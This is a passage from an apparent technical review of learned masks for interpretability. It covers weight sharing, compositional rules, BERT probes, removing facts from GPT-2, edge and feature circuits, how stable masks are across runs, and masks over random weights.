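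Each mask preserved its own operation perfectly and nearly eliminated the other. Multiplication used 3.8 times more weights than addition. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between, which makes sense because they use the same inputs and outputs. With only addition's weights, the feedforward network tended to add the numbers even when the input specified multiplication, while the LSTM tended to produce answers that were neither the sum nor the product.

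The results were less clear when the masks were inverted to remove an operation's weights. Removing addition's weights from the feedforward network reduced its accuracy to 13% on addition and 69% on multiplication. Removing multiplication's weights reduced accuracy to 17% on multiplication and 20% on addition. In the LSTM, removing either set reduced accuracy on both operations to 6% or lower. So the feedforward network can still do some multiplication without addition's weights, but neither network has two independent modules.

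### Adding twice

In a second experiment, the networks had to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. A programmer would write one addition routine and use it twice. If the networks also reused one routine, the masks for the two pairs should share most of their weights in the middle layers.

They shared few. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score about 1%.

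| Network | Tested on | Only pair 1's weights | Without pair 1's weights | Only pair 2's weights | Without pair 2's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Pair 1 | 100 | 20 | 1 | 92 |
| Feedforward | Pair 2 | 1 | 94 | 100 | 21 |
| LSTM, both pairs at once | Pair 1 | 100 | 2 | 1 | 99 |
| LSTM, both pairs at once | Pair 2 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | Pair 1 | 100 | 4 | 1 | 99 |
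| LSTM, one pair at a time | Pair 2 | 1 | 96 | 100 | 3 |

Removing the weights for one pair nearly always destroys that addition and leaves the other almost intact, which is among the clearest results of this kind.

However, the task itself creates part of the separation. Each pair has its own input and output weights, so removing them would disable that pair even if the middle layers were shared. Csordás and colleagues therefore repeated the test, inverting the mask only in the middle layers. In the input and output layers, they kept every weight that a mask for the full task had kept. Without pair 1's middle weights, the feedforward network scored 7% on pair 1 and 62% on pair 2, and the LSTM that received both pairs at once scored 16% and 97%. The separation remains, though it is weaker in the feedforward network.

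They then left the input and output layers unmasked, and the networks scored around 90% on both pairs, including the pair whose middle-layer weights had been removed. The middle layers evidently contain other weights that can do the same addition, but only with input and output weights that the full-task mask had removed. The mask therefore found weights sufficient for each addition, but the intact network did not need the ones in the middle layers.

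Redundant weights could also make sharing look rarer than it is. If several sets of weights could add either pair, the two masks might contain different sets. Csordás and colleagues copied the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other, so that the middle layers received both pairs in the same form. The masks then shared nearly all of their middle weights, which counts against this explanation because it shows that the method can detect reuse when it exists.

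### Why networks specialise but rarely reuse

Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks tend to use different weights for different functions but fail to reuse the same weights when a function is repeated. Weight sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on whether the operations were alike.

They suggest that the difficulty is moving information to the right place. To use one adder for both pairs, a network would have to deliver c and d to the adder in the same form as a and b, then send the result to a different output. In an ordinary network, the weights that move numbers also transform them, so learning to move them unchanged is hard, and learning addition a second time may be easier.

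An experiment with handwritten digits supports this. Each new task shuffled the pixels differently, so a new first layer could undo the shuffle and let the network reuse the later layers. Yet the network shared under 20% of its weights between tasks while it had free weights. When the researchers started each new mask with a preference for weights already in use, sharing in the later layers rose considerably, which shows that reuse was possible but ordinary training did not lead to it.

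They also looked for weights that only one category of image needs. They trained one mask on all ten categories of an image set and another on only nine. In a simple image classifier, the second mask lowered accuracy on the missing category by 40–60%, with little effect on the others. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network mistook airplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

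### Rules or memorised combinations

The same method can test whether a network has learned a general rule. SCAN is a set of artificial commands that a network must translate into actions, such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". In one version, the training examples contain "jump" only by itself, while the test examples combine it with other words. Networks trained on this version usually fail the test, but this might be only because the training set has too few examples of "jump".

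Csordás and colleagues ruled out this explanation by first training an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of commands, until both could handle the combinations, and then training a mask on the restricted examples. If the networks handled "jump twice" and "walk twice" with the same rule, the mask should have kept the rule, because "walk twice" still depends on it. But accuracy on the combinations with "jump" dropped sharply. The mask had removed almost half of the weights for the action "JUMP" in the LSTM's output layer. The researchers infer that the networks had learned to recognise particular combinations.

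That inference is plausible but could be wrong. A network with a general rule for "twice" would still need a way to apply it to "jump", and nothing in the mask's training examples requires that link, so the penalty could remove the link and leave the rule intact. Restoring only the missing output weights for "JUMP" would help distinguish these possibilities. If the network then handled the combinations again, the rule had probably survived.

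The same pattern appeared in school mathematics problems, where no single word was missing from the mask's training examples. Masks trained on easy problems made transformers trained on easy, medium and hard problems do worse on the hard ones. The SCAN result is therefore less likely to come only from the treatment of one word, although hard problems may also involve steps that easy ones never use.

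### Masks as probes of BERT

To test whether a language model represents a property such as each word's part of speech, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the model's internal numbers. A good score does not prove that the model represents the property, because the probe may have learned the task itself.

Cao and colleagues replaced the probe's extra layer with a mask over BERT's neurons, so that most of the computation must use weights BERT already has. A simple output classifier still needs training. They compared this subnetwork probe with an ordinary probe with one extra layer on labelling parts of speech, identifying grammatical relations between words, and finding names of people, places and organisations. They also ran both probes on copies of BERT with random weights, where a good probe should score poorly.

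Each cell gives the subnetwork probe's score first and the ordinary probe's second.

| Task | Trained BERT | All but the word representations randomised | Everything randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 / 90.3 | 87.5 / 86.5 | 71.5 / 69.2 |
| Grammatical relations | 86.9 / 76.7 | 54.3 / 54.1 | 39.8 / 42.8 |
| Names | 87.9 / 84.8 | 68.1 / 69.4 | 30.8 / 53.3 |

The subnetwork probe clearly does better than the ordinary probe on the trained model, scoring ten points higher on grammatical relations. Cao and colleagues also conclude that it is less able to learn tasks by itself, but the evidence for this is uneven. It scores much lower than the ordinary probe only for names in the fully randomised model, and for parts of speech it scores slightly higher on both random models.

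A stronger argument is that the mask needs little information. A mask with one value for each of BERT's 72 main matrices consists of 72 yes-or-no choices. It still scored high on parts of speech and grammatical relations, whereas the ordinary probe did much worse when its extra layer was limited to about 20,000 bits. Seventy-two choices seem too few to teach a network grammar, so most of the ability must come from BERT's weights and the output classifier.

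Cao and colleagues then increased the penalty as far as they could while keeping accuracy within 10% of fine-tuning's. The surviving weights for parts of speech were in the lowest layers, those for grammatical relations were higher up, and those for names were highest. An earlier study with ordinary probes had found the same order. In the model with a random encoder, the surviving weights were spread evenly over the layers, so the order is unlikely to come from the method alone.

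These tests show that part of BERT is sufficient for each task, but not that BERT relies on that part to fill in missing words, the task it was trained for. Testing this would require removing the part and checking whether BERT then makes grammatical mistakes.

### Separating the parts of one grammatical rule

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) asked whether a network trained only on a combined rule implements the parts of the rule separately. They tested both the subnetwork that the mask isolated and the network with that subnetwork removed.

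The language experiments used BERT-Small, a four-layer version of BERT. The model saw four sentences and had to pick the one that broke a rule. In one task, the rule was that the subject and the verb must both be singular. The sentence "the picture by the ministers interest people" breaks this rule because its verb is plural. A network could check the subject and the verb separately, or it could learn only what acceptable sentences look like as a whole.

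Lepori and colleagues trained the model to near-perfect accuracy on the combined rule, then trained a mask to keep only what it needed to check the subject. They used the steepening sigmoid of Savarese and colleagues. They evaluated the result on two sets of examples. In the target set, the odd sentence had the wrong kind of subject, and in the other set it had the wrong kind of verb. Writing $A$ for accuracy, they computed two differences:

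$$d_{\text{kept}}=A_{\text{kept}}(\text{target})-A_{\text{kept}}(\text{other}),$$

$$d_{\text{rest}}=A_{\text{rest}}(\text{target})-A_{\text{rest}}(\text{other}).$$

If the model checks the two parts separately, the first difference should be positive and the second negative. For example, the subnetwork for subjects might score 95% on subjects and 30% on verbs, for a difference of +65 points. The rest of the model might score 35% and 90%, for a difference of −55. If the model cannot check one part without the other, both differences should be about zero.

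In BERT-Small, the first difference was significantly positive for all four functions tested, which were checking the subject, the verb, a pronoun such as "herself", and the noun the pronoun refers to. The second difference was significantly negative for all of these except the verb. Results in image models were more mixed. In one model, the weights for checking whether one shape was inside another were separable from those for counting shapes. When the rule combined counting with whether the shapes touched, removing the weights for touching had the expected effect, but removing those for counting did not. When the rule combined being inside with touching, neither removal clearly had the expected effect. In the language experiments, networks with random weights did not show the expected pattern after the same removal.

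The second difference can be negative even if the other function was damaged. Scores of 25% and 40%, for example, would give −15 points even though the model had become bad at both. The names of the functions may also overstate what the subnetworks do. The subject was always the second word of the sentence, so a subnetwork for "checking the subject" could work by checking the second word. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their question is only whether the parts are separate.

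The researchers chose the mask training settings in a way that probably makes the separation look more typical than it is. For each model and function, they tried up to 24 combinations of learning rate, starting score and layers to mask. Among those that reached 90% accuracy on the function, they picked the one with the largest difference in the expected direction after removing the subnetwork. They made this choice on separate validation data, so the effect is unlikely to be just noise. But the experiment only shows that some mask can separate the functions, and an average mask might not.

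The differences in settings matter even more for the size of the subnetworks, because they included the starting scores, which strongly affect sparsity with this method. The subject's subnetworks contained between 324,000 and 2.7 million of 12.8 million weights for singular sentences, but only 50,000 to 167,000 for plural sentences. These sizes are therefore poor evidence of how many weights a function needs.

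Pretraining, the initial training on general text, made the separation more consistent. When BERT-Small started from pretrained weights, the gap between the two sets of examples after a subnetwork was removed was larger and varied less between runs. The subnetworks for singular verbs also shrank from 0.95–3.4 million weights to 17,000–65,000. But two of the three pretrained models failed to learn the singular pronoun task, and in the third the subnetwork for the pronoun took up half the weights. Pretraining did not obviously help the image models.

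### When the subnetwork outperforms the model

Kumon and Yanaka trained a small transformer to translate English into Japanese, and a masked subnetwork of it did far better than the whole model. If the mask had merely isolated a function, the two should have done about equally well. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam", but in the test sentences such phrases described indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat".

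The whole model translated 47.0% of these sentences correctly, and the subnetwork 91.4%. On a second task, converting sentences into logical formulas, accuracy rose from 55.3% to 91.2%. Kumon and Yanaka infer that some part of the trained model implements an algorithm that can handle such sentences.

However, the mask was trained on part of the test material, so it learned from sentences of the new type. A mask that keeps most of the weights has plenty of freedom to adapt the model to these sentences. The result could therefore reflect a hidden ability, but mask training could also have created much of that ability. In the harder case, where the phrases described subjects, translation accuracy rose from 0% to 57%, with large differences between runs.

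Kumon and Yanaka then tested what information the subnetwork relied on by erasing chosen kinds from the model's internal numbers, so that a linear classifier could no longer detect them. Erasing all information about how words group into phrases reduced accuracy to almost zero. If the subnetwork applied only a grammatical rule, erasing just the information about phrases attached to indirect objects should have done the same. It lowered accuracy much less, so the subnetwork must partly use some other method. They repeated the test on earlier versions of the model and found that this other method appeared early in training, while the grammatical one developed gradually.

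A mask trained on sentences meant to require the rule therefore selected weights that solve many of those sentences without using the rule. The training task shows what the subnetwork can do, but it took a separate experiment to find out how.

### Removing particular facts

Researchers can also train a mask to find weights whose removal destroys a function. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues, 2023) used this method to make GPT-2, an older family of language models, lose small sets of facts such as "a house is a building". The training loss rewards uncertainty about those facts. It penalizes removing more weights and changing the model's predictions for other facts or ordinary text.

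The table shows the rise in perplexity for the smallest GPT-2, averaged over seven sets of 11 to 19 facts. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Before any removal, it was 162.4 on the target facts, 73.2 on other facts and 37.7 on ordinary text.

| Removed part | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected weights | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights, same number | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
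| Selected neurons | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons, same number | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

Removing the selected weights damages the model's recall of the target facts and almost nothing else. This holds when the facts are reworded, so the mask is unlikely to have only disrupted particular sentences. The method also worked on larger models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Masks over whole neurons were less precise, probably because one neuron can serve several purposes.

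The mask is specific to its target because the training objective penalizes changes to other facts. Without that penalty, perplexity on those facts rose by about 1,700 because the mask also suppressed knowledge of the same general kind.

Even so, the removed weights may not store the facts. They make up 1.4% of the weights the mask covered, or roughly 600,000 weights for about a dozen facts. A weight can also be necessary for an answer without storing it. Suppose the correct answer "building" has a score of 3, while the wrong answer "car" receives +4 from one weight and −4 from another. Removing the second weight raises the score of "car" from 0 to 4, so the model answers "car" even though whatever produces the score for "building" is unchanged.

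Bayazit and colleagues also found that masks trained from different random starts shared only 3–4% of their weights. Removing the weights selected by three such masks together raised perplexity on the target facts about five times as much as removing the weights selected by one. So removing different sets of weights can suppress the same facts, and no single mask included all the weights involved.

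To test how lasting the damage was, Bayazit and colleagues removed weights relevant to a set of common-sense questions, then trained the model to answer such questions. When they trained only the output classifier, accuracy on the affected questions was 14.4 points lower than for the intact model, compared with 3.2 points lower after random removal. With LoRA, the gap was only 4.0 points, compared with 1.8 after random removal. The model may have relearned some of the facts, or it may have learned other ways to retrieve facts it still stored.

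### Masks over connections between components

These experiments show that one function can depend on a set of weights that another function largely does not need. They do not show what each weight in the set does, and hundreds of thousands of weights are too many to examine one by one. Applying the same optimisation to larger units makes the result easier to interpret, because there are fewer units and each has a more recognisable role.

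Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, masked the connections between components, called edges. An edge runs from the output of one attention head or MLP to the input of a later one. A transformer normally adds these outputs together, so a later component cannot receive one contribution without the others. Bhaskar and colleagues kept the contributions separate, which allowed them to calculate the input to component $i$ as

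$$\sum_j \bigl(z_{ji}\,y_j+(1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\bigr).$$

Here $y_j$ is the output of an earlier component, $z_{ji}$ is the mask value for the edge, and $\tilde y_j$ is the same component's output for a slightly altered prompt. For example, the original prompt might be "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the altered one might contain different names. Cutting an edge therefore replaces the information about who is involved but still supplies a realistic input, which setting a weight to zero does not guarantee.

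They trained the mask with the hard concrete method and a target sparsity, then rounded it. On GPT-2, this method found circuits that matched the whole model better than those from two earlier methods, especially on harder tasks. In one comparison on prompts like the one above, where each method removed 96.6% of the edges, the divergence from the whole model's predictions was 0.25 for the learned mask, 0.92 for a method that tests edges one at a time, and 3.47 for one that estimates each edge's importance from gradients. Mask training can take into account how edges work together, which both earlier methods largely don't.

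Bhaskar and colleagues also tested the method on two transformers whose circuits were known because a compiler had built them from short programs. One program reverses a list, and the other calculates what fraction of the symbols so far are x's. The mask recovered both circuits exactly. This is rare direct evidence that mask training can find the true connections, although networks built from a program are much tidier than trained ones.

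They then applied it to CodeLlama-13B, a language model for programming, using problems such as deciding whether "(not False) and True" is true. They trained one mask with prompts that contained only an instruction and another with prompts that also included three solved examples.

| Edges kept | Number of edges | Accuracy, instruction only | Accuracy, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,872,820 | 82.0 | 89.3 |
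| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.3 | 74.5 |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.8 | 87.3 |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.5 | 68.3 |

Two random sets of these sizes would share less than one edge on average, so an overlap of 653 strongly suggests that the model uses some of the same mechanisms for both kinds of prompt. The match in accuracy is less exact than it looks, because there are only two possible answers. The instruction circuit gave the same answer as the whole model on 90% of the prompts it was trained for.

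Even a circuit of 1,041 edges is hard to explain, and Bhaskar and colleagues examined only a small region of theirs by hand. They also warn that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

### Masks over learned features

Components such as attention heads often do several jobs at once, so knowing that two of them are connected may not explain much. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim research report, instead describes masks over features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a large set. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable thing, such as a name that has appeared before.

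The researchers placed four autoencoders about ten layers apart in Gemma 9B and trained a mask over their features with the steepening sigmoid. A 0 in the mask replaced a feature's activity with its average. One resulting circuit recovered 95% of the model's performance with fewer than 20 features, few enough for a person to read.

For a task about matching verbs to subjects, the circuit had 55 features. Replacing all 55 in the whole model with their averages removed the model's preference for the correct verb. Removing random groups of 14 instead mostly made the circuit and the whole model worse by similar amounts.

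The features also helped the researchers predict a mistake by the model. One task was to predict the output of Python code that looks up a name in a dictionary, which is a list of keys with a value for each. If the name is not among the keys, Python reports an error. The circuit relied heavily on features that detect repeated tokens, whether or not the repeated token was a key, so the researchers expected the model to make a mistake if the name appeared in the dictionary only as a value. It did so in the example they give, where it gave a probability of 66% to the start of a number and only 8% to the error message.

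One example is limited evidence, and a fuller test would compare many such dictionaries with similar ones that do not contain the name. Still, a list of features suggested this mistake, which a list of weight positions could hardly have done.

The circuits are readable, but the mask acts only at four points in the model, and all the weights between those points keep running. If the model computes a feature early and needs it at the end, the feature has to appear in the circuit at every masked point along the way, even if the layers between do nothing with it. The researchers therefore say that their circuits show which information the model needs, but not how or when it computes that information. Finding the connections that do the computing would require a further mask over the parts of the model between the four points.

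## Whether repeated runs find the same connections

If two training runs on the same frozen model and task produce masks that work equally well but select different weights, neither mask uniquely identifies the connections the task depends on. Each is only one set of changes that works. In language models, masks over single weights seem to differ from run to run. Masks over whole attention heads and neurons are more consistent, and in one small image classifier even masks over single weights are consistent.

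### Measuring the overlap

The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index. It is the number of weights that both masks select, divided by the number that at least one of them selects:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Intersection over union (IoU) ranges from 0 for masks with nothing in common to 1 for identical masks. It falls when one mask is larger than the other, so Csordás and colleagues sometimes divide the overlap by the size of the smaller mask instead. This makes little difference for repeated runs, which usually produce masks of similar size.

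An IoU means little until one knows what chance would give. If two masks each select a random share p of the weights, a given weight is in both with probability p² and in at least one with probability 2p − p². The expected overlap is therefore about

$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2}=\frac{p}{2-p}.$$

| Share each mask selects | IoU expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.025% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 5.3% |
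| 50% | 33% |
| 99.95% | 99.9% |

On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a mask that selects 0.05% contains about 180,000 weights, and two random masks of that size would have about 90 in common.

The last row matters because researchers can measure overlap between either the removed weights or the kept ones. Any two masks that each remove 0.05% of the weights agree on at least 99.9% of what they keep, so only the overlap between the removed weights is informative. When masks reduce a network to a small circuit, the overlap between the kept weights is more useful.

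Overlap above chance is also fairly weak evidence that the runs found connections that matter for the task. A score's gradient contains the weight as a factor, so the scores of large weights may move further than those of small ones. Two runs could then both select mostly large weights and overlap far more than random masks would, whether or not those weights mattered for the task. Random masks with the same mix of layers and weight sizes would be a fairer comparison.

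### Five runs of Mask Fine-Tuning

Zhang and colleagues trained five soft masks on Qwen2.5-0.5B, changing only the random seed. The masks had similar performance and sparsity, but the weights with low mask values differed between runs. Every score starts at the same value, so these differences presumably came mainly from the order of the training examples.

They do not report an IoU, and "different positions" could describe a wide range of overlaps. An overlap of 20% would be unstable by any ordinary standard, but it would also be 800 times what is expected by chance at this sparsity, which would suggest that training repeatedly selects some of the same weights. It would be easy to check for weights that all three runs selected. Three random masks of this size would share 0.045 weights on average, so even a handful of shared weights would need an explanation.

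The agreement in overall sparsity is much weaker evidence of structure. If each run removed every weight independently with a probability of 0.05%, the totals would typically differ from 180,000 by only about 400, but any two runs would remove almost none of the same weights. A stable total shows only that the probability of removal is stable, which is unsurprising when every run uses the same starting score and temperature.

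The table compares these weight-level masks with full fine-tuning and with block-level masks, which have one value per attention head or neuron. POPE tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture.

| Test | Head and neuron masks | Weight masks | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 31.8 | 35.1 | 33.3 |
| POPE | 86.5 | 87.5 | 86.1 |
| ScienceQA | 58.7 | 59.4 | 58.9 |
| TextVQA | 43.7 | 49.6 | 48.2 |

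The coarser masks score 5.9 points lower on TextVQA and 3.3 lower on MMMU, but at most one point lower on the other two tests. Settings chosen for the larger units might narrow the gap.

Across five seeds, the block-level masks were more consistent. Every run strongly suppressed head 7 in layer 0 and left most other heads active. Each run also suppressed about 400 neurons, concentrated in the same part of the model, especially layers 10–12.

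The result for head 7 is very unlikely to be chance. The model has 24 layers of 14 heads, or 336 in total. If every run suppressed one head at random, all five would suppress the same one about once in 13 billion attempts. The head could still stand out for a reason unrelated to pictures, such as unusually large weights. Training the same kind of mask on a text task would help settle this. If that mask also suppressed head 7, the suppression would reflect Qwen or the method more than what the picture tasks require.

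The evidence for the neurons is weaker because it shows how many neurons each run suppressed in each layer, but not which ones. Layers 10–12 contain 14,592 neurons. If every run picked 400 of them at random, two runs would share about 11, an IoU of 1.4%, yet a chart of neurons per layer would look much the same each time. Zhang and colleagues may well have found the same neurons repeatedly, but showing this would require an overlap figure.

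### A small network in which the masks agree

Csordás and colleagues obtained a very different result for single weights. They trained ten small image classifiers and picked ten random pairs of image categories for each. For every pair, they trained two masks separately on the same classifier, which gave 100 comparisons with a mean IoU of 93.3%.

For two masks of equal size, this means about 96.5% of the weights in one are also in the other. Random masks would overlap this much only if each kept 96.5% of the network. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because Csordás and colleagues chose pairs of categories to make the masks as sparse as possible, and in most of their networks the removed weights far outnumber the kept ones.

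Two differences from Mask Fine-Tuning could explain the gap. The classifier has about 390,000 weights, while the masks in Qwen2.5-0.5B cover roughly 900 times as many, and a smaller network has less room for interchangeable connections. The classifier had also already learned to recognise the categories, so its mask only had to find existing weights, whereas Qwen's masks had to adapt the model to a new task.

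The sparsity penalty probably matters more. It steadily lowers the score of every unneeded weight in every run, so the two runs find the same connections as long as the prediction loss keeps the same weights in both. Without a penalty, the score of a weight that makes little difference can drift either way, and chance may largely determine which scores fall far enough for their weights to count as removed.

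The number of possible solutions also depends on the share of weights removed. Few masks can strip a network close to the minimum number of weights it needs without losing accuracy, but a vast number can remove one weight in 2,000 from a network that tolerates many deletions.

The 93% figure is limited evidence that the masks map connections specific to particular categories, because there is no comparison between masks for different pairs of categories in the same classifier. If the mask for cats and trucks overlapped by 90% with the mask for birds and ships, most of the agreement between runs would come from weights that the classifier needs for any image. Csordás and colleagues also did the repeated runs on a classifier trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, although their main experiments with this classifier used dropout. They point out that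 dropout would encourage redundant sets of weights, which lower the IoU even when mask training works as well as it can.

A stable mask also may not be the only one that works. A sparsity penalty might make every run keep the same shortest route, giving an IoU of 100%, even though the network contains a slightly longer backup route.

### Heads recur more often than neurons

Other methods provide some evidence that larger units are more stable. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studied two models trained on protein sequences instead of text. The models had to fill in a hidden amino acid in a segment that occurs twice in the same protein. Pomerants and colleagues kept the components ranked highest by attribution, which estimates from gradients how much each component matters, rather than training masks. They did this five times on freshly sampled proteins,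 so their "seeds" also differ in the data used.

The table shows how many components appeared in at least four of the five runs, out of all those that appeared in any run.

| Model | Attention heads | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-3 | 149 of 180 (83%) | 3,394 of 9,461 (36%) |
| ESM-C | 102 of 124 (82%) | 3,510 of 19,233 (18%) |

Heads recur more often than neurons, but neurons still recur far more often than they would by chance. Each run on ESM-3 kept about 2.8% of roughly 200,000 neurons. If those neurons had been chosen at random, fewer than one would be expected to appear in four or more runs. Pomerants and colleagues suggest that much of the variation between runs comes from neurons that matter only for particular proteins, and from keeping a fixed percentage of neurons in every layer regardless of how many are important. H-MFT also removes a fixed share of every matrix, so it could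 have the same problem.

Other attribution results are less encouraging. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) looked for circuits of edges in GPT-2 and two versions of a Llama model with about a billion weights. They resampled the original examples to make 100 new data sets and used each one to search for a circuit. The mean intersection over union (IoU) was 0.56 across models and tasks, and the Llama circuits varied more than those in GPT-2. They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean IoU is above 0.8.

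Changing the settings had larger effects. For a task about predicting a later year, two versions of the method found circuits of 10 and 28 edges in the same Llama model. The circuits shared three edges, an IoU of 0.086. Each circuit's answer differed from the whole model's on about one prompt in five, so this performance test gives no reason to prefer either circuit.

Some of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues calculated each edge's exact effect in GPT-2, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. Gradient estimates were noisier, with a standard deviation often larger than the mean. A cut-off then amplifies small differences, because a slight change in an edge's estimated effect can move it into or out of the circuit. Mask training also averages over examples and ends with a cut-off, so it could have the same problem. Méloux and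 colleagues add that their measure counts all edges equally, and that a few important edges might be stable while the rest change.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies choices that a researcher could reasonably defend, such as what replaces a removed part and how large a circuit may be. The circuits it finds are more stable than random ones of the same size, with an instability of 0.27 compared with 0.42, so they carry information about the model. But the paper also reports that the circuits were functionally almost uncorrelated, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are slightly different descriptions of one mechanism.

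Researchers can make the selection stable by design. *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses 1,000 random deletion masks for each circuit in an image classifier. Over 40 seeds and 100 image categories, the mean IoU was 0.973. This largely rules out luck, but repeating a noisy selection many times can also give a stable but misleading answer. Like the threshold at the end of mask training, a rule that keeps whatever appears in most runs can leave out all of a set of interchangeable connections, and would do so every time.

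### Why many masks can work equally well

An example shows how redundancy produces different masks with the same performance. Suppose 1,000 connections each lower the score of the correct answer by 0.01, and the model answers correctly if the score rises by 1. Removing any 100 is enough, and there are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ ways to choose them. Two runs that each removed a random 100 would share about 10 connections, for an IoU of 5.3%. Each mask would correctly mark 100 connections that lower the score and leave the other 900 unmarked.

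Masks that keep a small circuit can vary in the same way. If a computation has ten steps and the network has three interchangeable connections for each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 minimal masks. Two of these masks chosen at random would share about three of their ten connections on average.

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if even unlimited data cannot determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether circuits are non-identifiable under the usual criteria. They used networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In this network, they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with every other node and connection removed.

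They then tried to explain each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activity. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent assignments, or about 45,500 in total. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

Some of the 85 circuits probably share a mechanism. Any circuit with perfect accuracy counts, so adding one harmless connection to a circuit produces a second one that is counted separately. Requiring the smallest circuit would remove many of these duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues found that choosing by simplicity did not narrow the explanations to one in their experiments. They also question whether one extra node is enough reason to reject an entirely different account of how the network works.

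It is unclear how far this applies to language models. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network but fell when a network was trained to compute up to four logic gates at once. In a somewhat larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. A language model is much larger than these networks and also performs many more tasks, so the two effects would work against each other.

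A "winning ticket" is a subnetwork that can reach about the same accuracy as the whole network when trained from the same starting weights. *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* (2020) compares tickets from one set of starting weights after removing half the connections. In most layers, two tickets shared 45–55% of their weights, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Because the tickets' weights are trained, this result offers little direct evidence about masks over a frozen model, but it shows that good subnetworks need not resemble one another.

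The best evidence of this kind for a frozen language model comes from Bayazit and colleagues, who trained masks to remove facts from GPT-2 and found that masks from different runs overlapped by 3–4%. If that figure is intersection over union (IoU), chance would give 0.7% for masks of that size, so the runs agreed more than chance would predict. Most of each mask was still specific to one run.

Méloux and colleagues consider the idea that uniqueness may not matter, since an explanation can be useful if it lets people predict or control a model. That seems right for someone who only wants a model that answers questions about pictures, although masks with equal scores may still behave differently on unfamiliar examples. It is much less reassuring for someone who wants to remove a dangerous ability, because they need to know about the alternatives that a mask leaves out.

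### Stable patterns above the level of single weights

Defenders of learned masks can argue that the positions of the removed connections may vary between runs while a coarser pattern stays the same. If the 1,000 interfering connections in the example above all came from one neuron, every run would weaken that neuron's influence, whichever 100 connections it removed. Zhang and colleagues similarly describe the repeated pattern over heads and neurons as easier to interpret than the positions of single weights.

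There is also a statistical reason to expect more stability from larger units. Multiplying a neuron's output by a mask value m has the same effect as multiplying all its n outgoing weights by m. By the chain rule, the gradient for m is the sum of gradient times weight over those connections:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial m}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i w_i.$$

Suppose each of the n terms has a small average μ and independent noise of size σ. Their sum then has an average of nμ and noise of √n σ, so its signal-to-noise ratio is √n times that of a single weight. A neuron in Qwen2.5-0.5B has 896 outgoing weights, which would make the ratio about 30 times higher. In practice, the terms can have opposite signs and cancel. Masking the whole neuron then achieves little, even though masking some of its connections would help.

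This defence is reasonable, but it implies that the positions in a single weight-level mask don't reliably show which connections matter. Two people who trained the same mask with different seeds would publish different lists of connections, and neither would have grounds to call the other's list wrong. The heads and neurons that matter might be stable across runs, but that claim needs its own evidence. One could add up the low values in each weight-level mask by neuron, then check whether the same neurons stand out in all five runs and whether they are the ones that the block-level masks suppress.

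The stable description also leaves out part of what the weight-level masks do. Unless better settings close the gap on TextVQA, some of the improvement there depends on changes within neurons and heads, where the runs differ.

A pattern that recurs across runs on one model may not appear in a retrained copy of it. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small language models repeatedly from different starting weights and matched each attention head to the most similar head in the same layer of the other copies. In a model with eight layers, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5, and the middle layers were generally the least stable. If Qwen behaves similarly, a retrained copy might well have a counterpart to head 7 in layer 0. There is less reason to expect counterparts to the suppressed neurons in the middle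 layers, although the study compared heads, not neurons.

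## What masks can extract from random weights

Training a mask, like ordinary training, adjusts a network until it does a task. If a masked model performs well, the mask may have isolated connections the model already used for the task, or it may have assembled the ability from unrelated weights. The second can happen even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing for a mask to find. With trained masks, such networks can sort photographs into categories and translate from German, so a good score from a masked model is weak evidence about what the whole model had learned.

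### Masking as a form of training

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) started this line of research by introducing winning tickets, the trainable subnetworks mentioned earlier. To find one, researchers train the whole network, remove the smallest weights, reset the others to their starting values and train them again. A winning ticket therefore gets its ability from training after the selection. With the masks in this section, the weights keep their random values, and training only determines which ones to remove.

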